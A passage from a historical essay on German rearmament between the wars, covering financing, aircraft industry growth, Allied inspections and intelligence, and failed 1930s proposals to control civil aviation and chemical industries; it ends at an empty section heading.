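A dictatorship could raise this money more easily than a democracy. Controls on moving capital abroad, in place since 1931, and later Nazi laws left Germans with few places to put their savings. Banks took in the savings and held the government's bills. The regime did not plan to repay most of these bills before the end of the decade.

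### What money could not buy

Tooze does not think the spending made Germany strong enough. In *How do we avoid the pitfalls of appeasement?*, he calls Nazi rearmament unbalanced and lacking strategic direction, and writes that it drove the military leadership to the edge of mutiny. He adds in *Chartbook Newsletter 25* that by the late 1930s Germany was visibly likely to end up inferior in naval and air armaments, the most capital-intensive kinds.

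The main limit was foreign currency. Germany had plenty of coal but had to import much of its other raw material, and it could pay for those imports only by exporting goods from factories that could otherwise have made weapons. Murray describes the resulting shortages. In the autumn of 1934 the rubber plants held stocks for two months' production. In 1937 the steel industry ran at barely 83 per cent of capacity because it lacked ore. In January 1939 Hitler cut the armed forces' allocation of steel by 30 per cent and of aluminium, the main material for airframes, by 47 per cent.

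The government could print more marks, but foreign suppliers wanted dollars and pounds. Extra money therefore bought a great deal in 1934, when workers and factories were idle, and much less by 1938.

### Britain's legal air force

Britain offers a partial test of what Germany lost under the treaty, because it kept an air force and an industry to supply it. Ritchie's doctoral thesis, *British Military Aircraft Production, 1935-41*, describes how the Air Ministry shared out design contracts among fourteen airframe firms in the 1920s. Eleven of them depended wholly or mainly on the ministry, which wanted to preserve a nucleus of firms that could expand in a war. It ordered an average of 646 aircraft a year between 1924 and 1930.

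These orders gave British firms practice that Luft Hansa's small orders could not give German ones. Hawker charged £3,160 for each Hart bomber under the first production contract. In 1931 the ministry invited other firms to bid, and Vickers, which relied more on unskilled workers, won at £1,800. Later contracts cut the price to £1,475. Some of the saving came out of the makers' profits, but several firms had now built the same modern bomber in quantity.

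Even so, Germany overtook Britain in aircraft production within two years of starting to rearm. German factories built 1,968 aircraft in 1934, while British factories built 1,108. In 1935 the totals were 3,183 and 1,807. Many of the German aircraft were trainers, but the 840 combat aircraft built in 1934 still outnumbered the 652 aircraft of all kinds that the British Air Ministry received that year.

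Britain rearmed more slowly mainly because it chose to spend less. Kiel Institute's *Germany and Europe should finance rising military spending through borrowing* attributes this to the Treasury, which insisted on a balanced budget and held back large defence investments until about 1937. In 1938 Britain spent 8 per cent of its national product on the military, about half of Germany's share. Chatham House's *What Britain can learn from its struggle to rearm in the 1930s* (2026) explains that politicians in 1935 faced a dilemma, because rearming too fast might wreck the economy for a war that never came, and rearming too slowly might encourage Germany. Tooze thinks the slow start was deliberate, since Britain was relying on a sound economy and on advanced naval and air forces. That strategy eventually succeeded, with American and Soviet help, but it did not deter Hitler.

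Britain had a legal air force, but Ritchie finds that British airframes were still backward in some respects in the mid-1930s. British firms then had to replace biplanes with all-metal monoplanes, which delayed production between 1935 and 1938. German firms had to make the same change at about the same time. Germany had missed more than a decade of experience in building military biplanes in quantity, but by 1935 much of that experience was losing its value.

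Britain later gained more from its legal industry. It had engine makers with proven designs, so the government could build "shadow" factories and have car makers run them, using methods passed on by the Bristol engine company. In 1938 the Air Ministry began planning for a capacity of 2,000 aircraft a month by the end of 1941. *On the planning of British aircraft production for the Second World War* (Brinkworth, 2018) reports that at the peak in 1944 the industry employed nearly two million people and delivered more than 2,500 aircraft a month.

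The comparison shows that a large, legal base could fall behind a small one with more money. But Germany had designers and factories too, so the comparison cannot show how the country would have fared with no base.

### How much delay would a smaller base have caused?

For a rough answer, suppose that an industry's workforce doubles every *d* months. Growing from *S* workers to *T* then takes log₂(*T*/*S*) doublings, or *d* × log₂(*T*/*S*) months. Growing from 4,000 workers to 64,000 takes four doublings, and growing from 2,000 takes five. Halving the starting workforce therefore delays reaching any target by one doubling time, and cutting it to a tenth delays it by about 3.3 doubling times.

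The German aircraft workforce grew 51-fold in the 68 months from the end of January 1933 to October 1938, which is 5.7 doublings, or an average of one every 12 months. At that rate, an industry that started at half its actual size would have reached the October 1938 workforce a year late, and one that started at a tenth would have reached it three years and four months late.

However, the growth was far from steady. The doubling times below follow from the employment figures on Weapons and Warfare.

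| Period | Growth of the workforce | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| End of January 1933 to start of 1934 | 4.2 times | 5 months |
| Start of 1934 to April 1935 | 3.5 times | 8 months |
| April 1935 to April 1936 | 1.9 times | 13 months |
| April 1936 to April 1937 | 1.5 times | 20 months |
| April 1937 to October 1938 | 1.2 times | 63 months |

Chambon's figures, which probably cover fewer firms, imply a doubling time of about seven months in the second half of 1933.

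The delay from starting with 2,000 workers instead of 4,000 depends on why growth later slowed. If the industry was approaching the size the state wanted, the smaller one would have reached 4,000 workers in five to seven months and then followed the real industry's path with that delay. But growth may have slowed because by 1936 the unemployed had found jobs and foreign currency was short. A smaller industry would have met those obstacles at the same dates, so it would have stayed at half the actual size. In October 1938 it would have had about 102,000 workers. The real industry passed that number in early 1936, more than two and a half years earlier.

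The hidden base, money and political will all mattered, so a reasonable middle estimate is that halving the base would have delayed rearmament by about a year. That could have mattered a great deal, because the Luftwaffe of September 1939 would have resembled that of 1938, when only about a quarter of the bomber crews it needed were fully trained. Nobody can know whether Hitler would have delayed the war as a result.

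### Where the model fails

The model treats workers as interchangeable, but an industry also needs designs, and doubling the staff does not halve the time needed to develop a design. Aircraft engines took five or six years to develop, whatever the air ministry demanded. If Germany had lost its engine designers in the 1920s, it would have had to wait years for new engines or buy foreign ones, however many workers it hired.

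Experienced staff also affect the growth rate. The 4,000 people employed in January 1933 included the foremen and engineers who could train the next 12,000. With only 400 people to train others, the industry would probably have taken longer than five months to double. The model holds the doubling time fixed, so it understates the harm from losing most of the 4,000.

The formula also has the opposite fault, in that it overstates the delay when the starting industry is very small. The predicted delay grows without limit as the starting size approaches zero, yet states do build new industries by moving people and machines from old ones. Britain built about ten aircraft a month when war broke out in 1914 and 2,500 a month in 1918. That is eight doublings in about four years, or one every six months, and Britain started from a smaller base than Germany had in 1933.

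### Which claims survive

Money and the will to spend it were necessary. Germany had its airline, aircraft designers and secret airfield for years before 1933, but no air force. The biggest change after Hitler took office was in spending, and output rose within a year. Murray and Budrass are therefore right to look for the causes of the expansion mainly after January 1933.

The skills of Germany's aircraft workers in 1933 mattered more than their number. Halving the workforce would probably have delayed Germany by between several months and two and a half years. Losing the few hundred people who could design airframes and engines might have delayed it longer, and money could not quickly have replaced them. The best evidence is the four-engined bomber, which still had no suitable engine two years after the ministry ordered its development.

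A weaker version of Johnson's claim holds for aircraft. The secret work saved time and trained people who were hard to replace, but it did not produce most of the designs the Luftwaffe went to war with. His stronger claim may be true of tanks, where civilian industry could contribute less.

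## What did inspectors and intelligence services see, and why was Germany not stopped?

Britain and France knew about much of Germany's illegal rearmament as it happened. Their inspectors supervised the destruction of millions of weapons, and after the inspectors left in 1927, military attachés and intelligence staffs kept a fairly accurate account of what the Reichswehr was doing. The two governments found out about the Soviet bases late, and after 1933 they misjudged how fast an air force could grow. In most other cases the Allies knew of a violation but could not agree on how to respond.

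### What the inspectors destroyed

In July 1922 a British minister gave Parliament the military control commission's latest totals, recorded in Hansard (1922).

| Weapon | Surrendered | Destroyed so far |
|---|---|---|
| Guns and gun barrels | 33,484 | 33,410 |
| Machine guns | 87,377 | 87,351 |
| Rifles and carbines | 4,382,839 | 4,369,330 |

Tanner cites a higher newspaper count from May 1922, of 5,855,000 rifles and carbines and 104,000 machine guns. That count may include weapons the Germans destroyed before the inspectors arrived.

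Nobody knows what share of Germany's weapons these totals represent. The treaty came into force more than six months after Germany signed it, and in the meantime the army demobilised with no inspectors present. Hundreds of thousands of weapons passed to civilians, and the Allies never obtained reliable figures for what Germany had held at the armistice.

The commission believed in 1922 that only a negligible number of guns, machine guns and rifles remained hidden. On 26 February 1927, less than a month after the inspectors left, the new army commander, General Wilhelm Heye, told the German cabinet that the illegal stocks included about 350,000 rifles, 12,000 machine guns and 675 artillery pieces. Burns and Urquidi (1968), in *Disarmament in Perspective*, a study for the US government's arms control agency, treat his report as perhaps the most reliable estimate of these stocks. Some of the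 weapons may have been new or imported, but the rifles alone were enough to arm three armies of the size the treaty allowed.

Heye, however, was complaining that the army was weak. He thought its ammunition would last only one day of battle, and he said it had no tanks, gas weapons or pilots. He wanted the cabinet's support for more rearmament, and his claim about pilots was an exaggeration, since Lipetsk was already training them. Judging by his figures, the inspectors seem to have missed many small arms but very little of the heavy equipment an army needs to attack.

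By 1924 the inspectors had visited nearly 7,000 factories and cleared 6,920 of them to reopen. Their engineers destroyed shell presses, gun lathes, powder plants and some of the cells that produced chlorine. General Francis Bingham, the British officer in charge of this work, admitted that the owners could convert the factories back to making arms in a war.

### Obstruction and paid informers

Inspectors relied on German liaison officers to get into barracks and factories. Some of these officers delayed visits by warning that a crowd might attack the inspectors. Others failed to appear, which gave the officer in charge of the site an excuse to refuse entry. In January 1921 the naval commission reported that obstruction had almost stopped the destruction of war material. Crowds stoned Allied vehicles at Ingolstadt in October 1922 and at Passau a month later. Bingham regarded these attacks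 as exceptions and thought the rest of the work had gone smoothly.

The inspectors were also thinly spread. The air commission started with 258 officers and had only 70 left by August 1921, when it still had weapons to dispose of.

To make up for poor cooperation, the commission bought information. Tanner quotes an order allowing inspectors to pay informers up to 2.5 per cent of the value of any hidden material found, capped at 10,000 marks. The German government had to advance the funds for these payments. Tanner also repeats the commission's claim that it received 20 million denunciations, which cannot be right because it would mean roughly one for every three Germans.

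Informers were still important. According to a press summary in Papers Past, the commission kept parts of its 1925 report secret to protect Germans who had helped it. The biggest find in that report was at a factory in Wittenau, where inspectors discovered 113,000 unfinished rifle barrels and 17,000 unfinished machine-gun barrels. At a plant in Saxony, they found 600 hidden barrels for 105-millimetre guns.

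### Did disarmament work while the inspectors were there?

In September 1922 the Allies listed five matters that Germany still had to settle, including the conversion of certain factories and the organisation of the police. The Ruhr crisis then stopped the inspections. When they resumed in September 1924, the commission made more than 2,000 visits over five months in a general inspection. Tanner reports that Germany had complied in 95 per cent of cases. The Allies used the same evidence to draw up a list of thirteen violations, with several dozen specific charges, and sent it to Berlin in June 1925.

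The two results are compatible because Germany had done most of what the treaty required, but some of what remained was important. A percentage of this kind presumably gives a missing document the same weight as a revived General Staff, which was one of the thirteen violations.

The Allies could also apply pressure by delaying their withdrawal from the Rhineland. They were due to leave the northern zone, around Cologne, on 10 January 1925, but stayed because of the violations. In October the arms maker Krupp at last began to demolish its large gun-making plants, and Germany sent a detailed reply to the charges. The troops left by the end of January 1926, although Germany had not settled every point. When the Allies announced in December 1926 that the commission would leave, they listed only two open questions, fortifications on the eastern border and arms exports.

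The best evidence that disarmament worked comes from the years after the commission left. In 1931 the Reichswehr had ten tanks and 70 military aircraft. In March 1933 its commanders reported having enough ammunition for fourteen days of war with Poland. Burns and Urquidi also cite the historian Berenice Carroll, who studied the army's mobilisation plans and found no significant increase in rearmament after the inspectors left. She argues that Germany held back because the treaty's limits were part of German law, many Germans approved of them, and ministers did not want a scandal to spoil their diplomacy.

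Carroll's finding does not cover the army's work abroad. Germany did more secret development at Lipetsk after the inspectors left, even if it stored few extra weapons at home.

The commissions could go anywhere in Germany, but the most valuable violations were taking place outside it. Burns and Urquidi write that the early military agreements with Moscow remained unknown to the Allies, so their conclusion that no important evasion escaped the commissions goes too far. Tanner says there were early signs of collusion but no hard evidence.

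### Who wrote that Germany "never disarmed"?

The best-known verdict on the inspections is that Germany "has never disarmed, has never had the intention of disarming" and spent seven years deceiving the commission. Ian Johnson, in War on the Rocks, attributes it to the commission's final report of January 1927. Other writers credit it to Brigadier J. H. Morgan, the British representative on the section that checked the size of the German army.

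The final report certainly existed. Anthony Eden, then a junior minister, told Parliament in November 1933 that the Allies had sent it to the League of Nations on 22 July 1927 and that the League kept it in its archives (Hansard (1933)). He said it was for the League to decide whether to publish it. UN Archives Geneva's catalogue entry *Control of Disarmament of Ex-Central Powers, Germany* (1930) shows that the file is now open to the public, so a researcher could settle the question by checking the text.

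Until someone does, Morgan seems the likelier author. The sentence fits his views better than those of an Allied body whose British and French members rarely agreed about German intentions. Morgan had argued for years that German officers were planning a war of revenge, and his superiors had rejected his calls for stricter control. In May 1925, *Disarming Germany*, an article in New Zealand's Patea & Waverley Press, used his account to argue that the Germans were still obstructing the commission after five years. He later published a book on the subject, *Assize of Arms*, and his reputation rose after war broke out in 1939.

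The first half of the verdict is wrong about German strength, because an army with ten tanks in 1931 had been disarmed by any ordinary standard. The second half, about intentions and deception, is largely right about the army's leaders but less fair to the civilian government, which passed and enforced much of the disarmament legislation.

### What Britain and France knew after 1927

After the commission left, the Allies relied on attachés, spies and published material. Marshal Foch's military committee at Versailles searched German newspapers and company catalogues for violations. In 1928 it found a press report that seaplanes had taken part in German naval manoeuvres. In January 1929 it found that the aircraft maker Rohrbach was advertising military aircraft, to be built at its Copenhagen branch.

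Foch sent such cases to the Conference of Ambassadors, the Allied body in Paris that supervised how the treaty was carried out. When he asked for action over the seaplanes, the British representative refused to sign a protest, arguing that the League was now responsible. The Conference was dissolved in 1931, and the League never investigated Germany.

Two British reports show how much the British army knew about German violations. In January 1930 General George Milne, the head of the army, described eight kinds of violation. His staff had found a section called "Generalstab" (General Staff) in the German defence ministry's telephone directory that was missing from the official army list. They estimated that about 7,000 men had received illegal training in 1929, and they had information on illegal arms production at eight plants. Milne also noted that Germany's chemical industry could switch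 quickly to war production.

The second report, by the military attaché Colonel James Marshall-Cornwall, covered 1931. At manoeuvres he examined a dummy anti-tank gun with a wooden barrel but a real steel carriage, shield and sights. He reasoned that the army could turn such dummies into working weapons within hours if it was secretly storing metal barrels. He also knew that the Reichswehr was still cooperating with the Soviet Union.

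Milne and Marshall-Cornwall both judged that the violations were not yet dangerous. Milne thought the German army was no threat to peace but was laying the foundations for a large expansion when politics allowed. Marshall-Cornwall also expected the danger to grow. Their judgement fits the later evidence on tanks and ammunition, and they correctly saw that Germany's latent capability mattered more than its existing forces.

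French intelligence was similarly good in the first year of Nazi rule. In November 1933 the deputy Georges Mandel told the French parliament that Germany's eighteen aircraft factories were working at full speed. The head of French military intelligence privately told the British attaché that the factories had recently become busier but were not at full speed. The French general staff also believed that the German industry was preparing for mass production, and Milch was in fact leading such preparations.

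### How well did Britain count German aircraft?

British estimates of German air strength were much less accurate than the reports on the army. The first three rows below come from Burns and Urquidi, and the last is Wilhelm Deist's count from the earlier discussion of the Luftwaffe's growth.

| Date and type of figure | Fighters | Bombers | Reconnaissance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1931, later historian's count | 15 | 26 | 29 | 70 |
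| 1932, British estimate | 185, including reconnaissance | 36 | Included with fighters | 221 |
| 1934, British estimate | 167 | 67 | 42 | 276 |
| End of 1934, later historian's count | 99 | 270 | 303 | 672 |

The estimate for 1932 was probably too high, since it was three times the previous year's actual strength and Germany was buying few aircraft. The estimate for 1934 is harder to judge because the Luftwaffe grew quickly that year, and a figure that was fair in the spring would have been far too low by December. The largest gap is in bombers. Many of the 270 were Ju 52s, which Lufthansa also flew, so observers may have had trouble telling which belonged to the air force.

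In November 1934 Stanley Baldwin, a senior minister who became prime minister the following June, assured Parliament that Germany had less than half of Britain's air strength in Europe. He expected Britain still to lead by nearly 50 per cent a year later. On 25 March 1935 Hitler told the visiting foreign secretary, John Simon, that Germany had already reached parity with Britain in the air. On 22 May Baldwin admitted to Parliament that his forecast had been "completely wrong".

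Whether Hitler's claim was true depended on which aircraft he counted, since fewer than half of the Luftwaffe's were fit for combat that spring. Burns and Urquidi cite a study that found he tried to hide rearmament until Germany had safely recovered the Saar, a coal-mining region under League administration, on 1 March 1935. After that he had a reason to exaggerate, because he wanted other governments to think Germany was stronger than it was.

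Baldwin's forecast was wrong even if Hitler was bluffing. British officials knew that German factories were expanding, but they did not foresee how quickly a government could increase output once it stopped worrying about cost. They could not have learned this from the size of the aircraft industry in 1933.

### Failures of detection and failures of response

The record looks different from one violation to the next.

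| Violation | What the Allies knew | What they did | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden rifles and machine guns | Part of the stocks, mostly from searches and informers | Destroyed what they found | Detection |
| Subsidised sport-flying schools | The pupils' names, but not their secret agreements | Obtained an end to the subsidy in 1926 | Partial detection; the response worked for a time |
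| Revived General Staff | Its existence, from 1923–24 | Protested, then left the matter unresolved | Response |
| Bases in the Soviet Union | Hints at first; press reports from December 1926 | Took no action | Detection, then response |
| Military aircraft offered by Rohrbach | The firm's own advertising, by 1929 | Took no effective action | Response |
| Aircraft factories restarting in 1933 | The number of factories and their rising activity | Dropped a planned complaint to the League | Response |
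| Growth of the Luftwaffe in 1934 | That it was growing, but not how fast | Britain enlarged its own air force in 1935 | Forecasting |

Better detection would have helped most with the German bases in the Soviet Union before 1926. After that, it would have changed little, because the Allies were already failing to act on what they knew.

### Why the Allies did not act

The National Institute for Public Policy (2018), an American think tank, includes Germany in a study of undisputed violations, but the Allies disagreed about what the violations meant. At a conference in San Remo in April 1920, the Italian prime minister, Francesco Nitti, said that they could either accuse Germany of bad faith or accept that it faced real difficulties. He and Lloyd George believed the difficulties were real, while the French premier, Alexandre Millerand, believed Germany was acting in bad faith. Extending the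 deadlines made sense if Germany could not comply in time, but would only give it time to cheat if it was unwilling to comply. More inspections could not easily settle this, because both sides already accepted that Germany was behind schedule and disagreed about the reason. The publisher's summary of Richard Shuster's history of the inspections, *German Disarmament After World War I* (Routledge), lists these divergent Allied priorities among the book's three main themes.

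**The Ruhr occupation** made force look like a poor tool. The threat of force had worked in May 1921, when Germany accepted the London ultimatum and sped up its disarmament. But when France and Belgium used the harshest penalty available and occupied the Ruhr in January 1923, over unpaid reparations, Britain refused to take part and Germany stopped cooperating with the inspectors. Inspectors made only three visits that year, and the Allies lost most of their ability to see what Germany was doing.

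**Better relations with Germany** then seemed more important to the Allies than full compliance. Germany accepted its western borders in the Locarno agreements of 1925, and Morgan claimed that the Allies withdrew the commission in return. The timing supports his claim, since the *Manchester Guardian* exposed the work in the Soviet Union on 3 December 1926 and the Allies announced on 11 December that the inspectors would leave. Tanner says that by then the Allies feared a German alliance with Moscow more than the violations. Johnson also points to American indifference and to British and American firms that wanted business in Germany.

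**Sympathy for Germany** affected even the officers who reported the violations, and they gave their government little reason to punish Germany. Marshall-Cornwall wrote that "petty restrictions engender petty evasions". He thought most Britons, had they been German, would have joined the Stahlhelm, a nationalist veterans' league that gave its members military training.

Britain's handling of a French dossier in 1933 shows how these motives combined. France sent Britain its evidence of German rearmament on 4 August and asked for comments. Britain did not reply. The French ambassador raised the matter in September, as did the premier, Édouard Daladier, when he met Simon in Paris. The War Office agreed with about 90 per cent of the evidence, but in November, after Germany had walked out of the disarmament talks in Geneva, Simon said that examining the evidence might embarrass those talks.

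In December Simon gave another reason, that much of Britain's information came from secret sources and could not serve as public proof. An inspector could openly report a hidden gun barrel, but a government that cited a spy's report might lose the spy. After intelligence officers replaced inspectors, the Allies were still informed but had less evidence they could use in public. But France had offered to present its own case, so secrecy cannot fully explain the British refusal. On 22 January 1934 the Foreign Office warned that taking the case to the League would bring Britain and France into "direct conflict", and France apparently dropped it.

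Three months later the Foreign Office admitted internally that it had been inclined to take the violations for granted. It had hoped that a new disarmament treaty would replace the Versailles limits and make some German rearmament legal. This hope was reasonable in 1932, but after Germany left the disarmament conference in October 1933, waiting for a treaty mainly gave Milch time to build aircraft.

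**Fear of German strength** became another reason for caution. Baldwin had told Parliament in November 1932 that "the bomber will always get through", and many people expected air raids to destroy cities within days of a declaration of war. The French also came to overestimate the German army. In October 1933 their general staff estimated its strength at about 140,000 men, a figure between two later estimates. In February 1934 Marshal Philippe Pétain told the French government that Germany had 840,000 trained men, but that total included members of Nazi paramilitary groups who mostly trained at weekends.

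When German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland in March 1936, French leaders did not realise how much stronger their own forces were.

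## Could the civilian industries themselves have been controlled?

Germany's airline and chemical works were lawful, so better enforcement of the Treaty of Versailles would not have limited them. Between 1927 and 1933, League of Nations committees, the French and British governments and the former gas officer Victor Lefebure looked for ways to control such industries in every country, not only Germany. In *Technological Internationalism* (2021), the historian Waqar Zaidi calls the proposals of this period astonishing and radical for their time, but governments adopted none of them. Later regimes did control German aviation and the world's chemical industry, but under conditions that did not exist in the 1920s.

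### The League's studies of civil flying

In 1927 a committee of civil aviation experts advised the commission preparing the disarmament conference. The experts proposed economic agreements between airlines of different countries, according to the minutes of a later League of Nations committee. They presumably hoped that an airline with foreign partners would depend less on its own government.

The League then commissioned four studies, published as *Enquiries into the economic, administrative and legal situation of international air navigation* (1930). One, by the retired British air force general P. R. C. Groves, covered the relations between civil and military aviation. In July 1930 an Air Transport Co-operation Committee met in Geneva to consider the studies. Its members included a German transport official and the heads of civil aviation in Britain and Italy.

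The League of Nations' *Report on the First Session* (1930) records that the committee declined to discuss military aviation because that was a matter for the disarmament bodies. The committee instead planned work on air mail, night lighting and a common timetable. It also noted that in most cases the law prevented an airline from owning aircraft registered in different countries, which an international airline would have needed.

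The people who knew most about airlines had therefore left the military question to the disarmament delegates, who knew much less about them. In March 1932, six weeks after the conference opened, its Air Commission was still asking governments for basic facts about their civil fleets. The League of Nations' *Collection of Replies to the Questionnaires* (1932) lists 10,673 civil aeroplanes and 17,701 licensed pilots in the United States on 1 January 1932. But of the 7,305 licensed aeroplanes that the survey listed by type and capacity, only 885 were landplanes with a closed cabin and five or more seats. Another 103 were closed-cabin seaplanes or amphibians with at least four seats. A rule that covered only large aircraft would have left most private flying unaffected.

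### The French plan of 1932

France proposed such a rule on 5 February 1932, three days after the conference opened. The plan, printed in the League of Nations' *Conference Documents, Volume I* (1932), sorted aircraft by empty weight, because heavy aircraft could carry large bomb loads deep into another country. France left the limits (x, y and z below) blank for the conference to fill in.

| Aircraft | Who could have it |
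|---|---|
| Civil, below x tons | Anyone |
| Civil, above x tons | Only an international air transport service under the League |
| Military, below z tons | National air forces, without conditions |
| Military, between z and y tons | National air forces that agreed to lend them to the League and let it inspect them |
| Military, above y tons | Only an international air force under the League |

Under one proposal, the League could have requisitioned the international airliners at any time. Zaidi (Cambridge University Press) describes similar proposals that would have left individual countries with only light aircraft.

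France explained its reasoning in April, in the League of Nations' *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation's Proposals* (1932). If a government could turn an airliner into a bomber by fitting weapons to it, no country could safely limit its air force while a neighbour's airline was growing. The Nine Rules had dealt with this by keeping German civil aircraft slow and weak. France now wanted airliners to keep improving, but under international ownership. International Air Transport Unions would own the large aircraft and license companies to fly them. Member states would vote on routes, and each would supply a fair share of the pilots and receive a fair share of the orders for new aircraft.

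The French delegation admitted that a weight limit might not be enough and that engine power might need a limit too. A more serious weakness of the plan was that governments could seize the airliners, since these would land at airfields that belonged to national governments and local staff could service them. Governments would promise not to seize them, but one about to start a war would have little reason to keep that promise.

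The French plan would also have done little about the rest of Germany's latent capability. It dealt with airliners that could serve as auxiliary bombers but guaranteed work for aircraft factories and pilots in every member state. Germany's designers and instructors were harder to replace than its airliners, and the plan might have given them steadier work than Luft Hansa did.

France attached political conditions that few governments would accept. It wanted compulsory arbitration of disputes, an agreed definition of an aggressor and an authority that could quickly order the international force into action. Nothing would take effect until every party had ratified the treaty. *World police for world peace* (2009), a historical paper, explains that an international air force meant giving up command of some or all of a country's aircraft to a body such as the League. Spain went further than France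 and proposed abolishing military aviation. But according to Airminded's *Ban the airship* (2010), the proposals on bombers collapsed because each delegation guarded its national interests.

### The British draft of 1933

Britain proposed supervising airlines while leaving them in national hands. In February 1933 Anthony Eden, speaking for Britain in Geneva, warned that unregulated air development would bring "stark tragedy". The American delegate, Hugh Gibson, replied that his country's geographical position made international control neither feasible nor desirable, according to the press report *Regulation of Aviation*. The United States had 111 domestic air routes and no hostile neighbour within bombing range, so controls would have restricted a large industry and made the country little safer.

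In March the British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, presented a complete draft treaty. It would have limited the largest air forces to 500 aircraft each and banned bombing from the air, except for "police purposes" in outlying regions. It also aimed to abolish military aircraft completely, on condition that states could effectively supervise civil aviation. Eden later stressed to Parliament that the British proposals meant supervision or control, "not internationalisation" (Hansard, 1935).

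The draft left it to a Permanent Disarmament Commission to decide how supervision would work, and the Commission would exist only once the treaty was in force. Governments therefore had to accept supervision in principle before they knew what inspectors would be allowed to see. Britain's wish to keep bombing rebels in its empire also weakened its case for abolition.

Germany's record gave reason to doubt that supervision would be enough. Germany had sent the Allies lists of its sport-flying pupils, but the lists did not show which pupils had secretly promised to serve in a war.

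Germany, the country that most worried the others, left the conference in October 1933. In April 1934, MacDonald told Parliament that the government had considered international control in all its aspects and that many versions of it were possible (Hansard, 1934). Zaidi notes that the Baruch Plan, which the United Nations discussed in 1946, revived the idea of international control for atomic energy. This attempt failed because of the nuclear arms race and the Cold War.

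### Lefebure's slow steps

Lefebure had long wanted international control of chemical weapons. In 1921 he told the Grotius Society, a British association for international law, that scientists would gladly stop working on gas if an international body could prevent other nations from gaining an unfair advantage. The online history *League of Nations* summarises the speech.

His book *Scientific Disarmament* (1931) proposed that treaties should control the steps in rearmament with the longest conversion time. Suppose a country needs a week to fit bomb racks and five years to develop a suitable engine. Banning bomb racks would delay its bombers by a week at most, while a treaty that kept it from having the engine ready would delay them by years and give its neighbours time to respond.

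The Spectator (1931) reported the book's main conclusion that controlling the manufacture of chemical weapons was the most important single disarmament measure. This is hard to reconcile with the principle, because Lefebure had argued ten years earlier that dye works could switch to making gas within weeks. If he was right, gas was especially dangerous, but its manufacture had few slow steps for a treaty to control. The reviewer found the conclusion sensible but thought the most fundamental problem of disarmament lay beyond the book's scope.

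Governments also lacked a legal basis for controlling chemical production. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas in war but not its manufacture or possession. The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol* explains that the protocol's negotiators had no legal way to regulate production, because no formal international treaty yet outlawed even the use of chemical weapons. Article 171 of the Versailles treaty did forbid Germany to make gas, but any wider scheme would have needed a general ban on making it.

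### Why the League's chemical experts gave up

In late 1932 a special committee at the disarmament conference considered whether such a ban could work. Its members came from ten countries, including Britain, France, Italy and the United States, but not Germany, which had the largest chemical industry in Europe. The League of Nations' *Reply to the Questionnaire Submitted by the Bureau to the Special Committee* (1932) examines the options in detail.

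A ban on substances used only for war was possible but would have been weak. The committee could name a few, such as mustard gas, but any list would soon be out of date. Factories could also quickly make mustard gas from common materials such as thiodiglycol, sulphur chloride and ethylene.

**Trade statistics** did not show what happened to a chemical after its sale, or how much a factory could produce.

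Factory inspection already worked for some taxed products, including salt and alcohol, but inspectors had to be in the factories permanently or free to enter at any moment. Since one chemical could be converted into many others, inspectors looking for poison gas would have to watch almost the whole industry. The committee thought this would destroy commercial secrecy. It also expected firms to evade the inspectors by storing half-finished products or hiding spare parts that would let them expand output.

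Limits on stocks would have to be too generous to be useful, since a change in fashion might leave a dye maker with large stocks, and the weather might do the same to a fertiliser maker.

Evidence of intent was equally hard to find. A government might subsidise nitrogen for its farmers or for its explosives factories, and the committee saw no way to prove which.

The committee concluded that a ban on preparing for chemical warfare was "not of much practical effect". Its few suggestions included government licences for making mustard gas and, more controversially, a professional society that would expel chemists who worked on weapons.

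The committee was right about most of the technical difficulties, but it dismissed the value of delay too easily. It objected that supervision would only postpone chemical warfare, because factories could convert once war began. But in the First World War, France needed eleven months and Britain fourteen to respond in kind to Germany's mustard gas, so a delay of a few months could matter a great deal. The stronger objection was that governments would have had to open almost every chemical factory to foreigners to gain that delay.

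### Vaynman and Volpe's theory

*Dual Use Deception* (2023), by the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe, offers a general explanation of why states manage to control some dual-use technologies but not others. An arms agreement must reveal enough for each side to catch cheating, but not so much that inspectors learn other military secrets. Two properties of a technology affect this balance.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. When it is low, inspectors have to look more closely. Vaynman and Volpe judge distinguishability by a technology's physical features, how people develop it, how armed forces deploy it and how quickly the civilian version can be converted into a weapon.

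Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When it is high, inspectors are likely to see things unrelated to the agreement. For example, an inspector who visits a shipyard to count battleships may learn about other warships there.

The two properties give four combinations.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Few barriers to agreement, as with long-range missiles | Agreement possible with limited inspection, as with aircraft |
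| **Hard to distinguish** | Agreement possible with intrusive inspection, as with nuclear technology | A "dead zone" with almost no agreements, as with cyber weapons |

Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 military technologies and found strong support for it, though they accept that politics as well as technology affects the outcome. The test depends on their judgement in classifying each technology, so the two classifications that concern Germany are worth checking.

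### Do the codings fit German aircraft?

In their online appendix, Vaynman and Volpe code aircraft as highly distinguishable for the whole period from 1903 to 2020. They argue that combat aircraft had no civilian equivalent and that civilian and combat aircraft grew further apart in the 1920s and 1930s. Airlines wanted range, comfort and economy, while air forces wanted speed and agility. Vaynman and Volpe also code aircraft as highly integrated, because both civilians and armed forces used them for many purposes.

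The secret airfield at Lipetsk supports the first coding, because the Reichswehr went there to do work that any observer in Germany would have recognised as military.

Converted Ju 52 airliners were among the Luftwaffe's main bombers at the end of 1934, which is evidence against Vaynman and Volpe's claim that civil and military users generally shared aircraft only for transport. The bombers' resemblance to Lufthansa's aircraft may also help explain why Britain undercounted German bombers that year.

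The coding is therefore right about good combat aircraft and less reliable for the improvised ones of 1933 to 1935. By 1937 Germany was replacing the Ju 52 with bombers that could not serve as ordinary airliners. But foreign governments faced the improvised force when they had the best chance of stopping German rearmament.

The appendix also leaves out much of what mattered in Germany. Vaynman and Volpe study finished weapons, so they do not code engines or factories separately. They say they would code internal combustion engines and industrial manufacturing as hard to distinguish and widely used, which puts them in the dead zone. A treaty in 1932 could have counted bombers but could not easily have separated the skills and machinery for making them from those for making airliners.

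Their list of aircraft agreements runs from Versailles to the New START treaty of 2010 but omits the failed conference of 1932. The conference's Air Commission had agreed that any limit on air forces depended on preventing the military use of civil aircraft, whereas the theory suggests that aircraft should have been fairly easy to limit. Politics may explain the failure, which would be consistent with the theory, but the delegates thought the technology was a large part of the problem.

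### Do they fit German chemicals?

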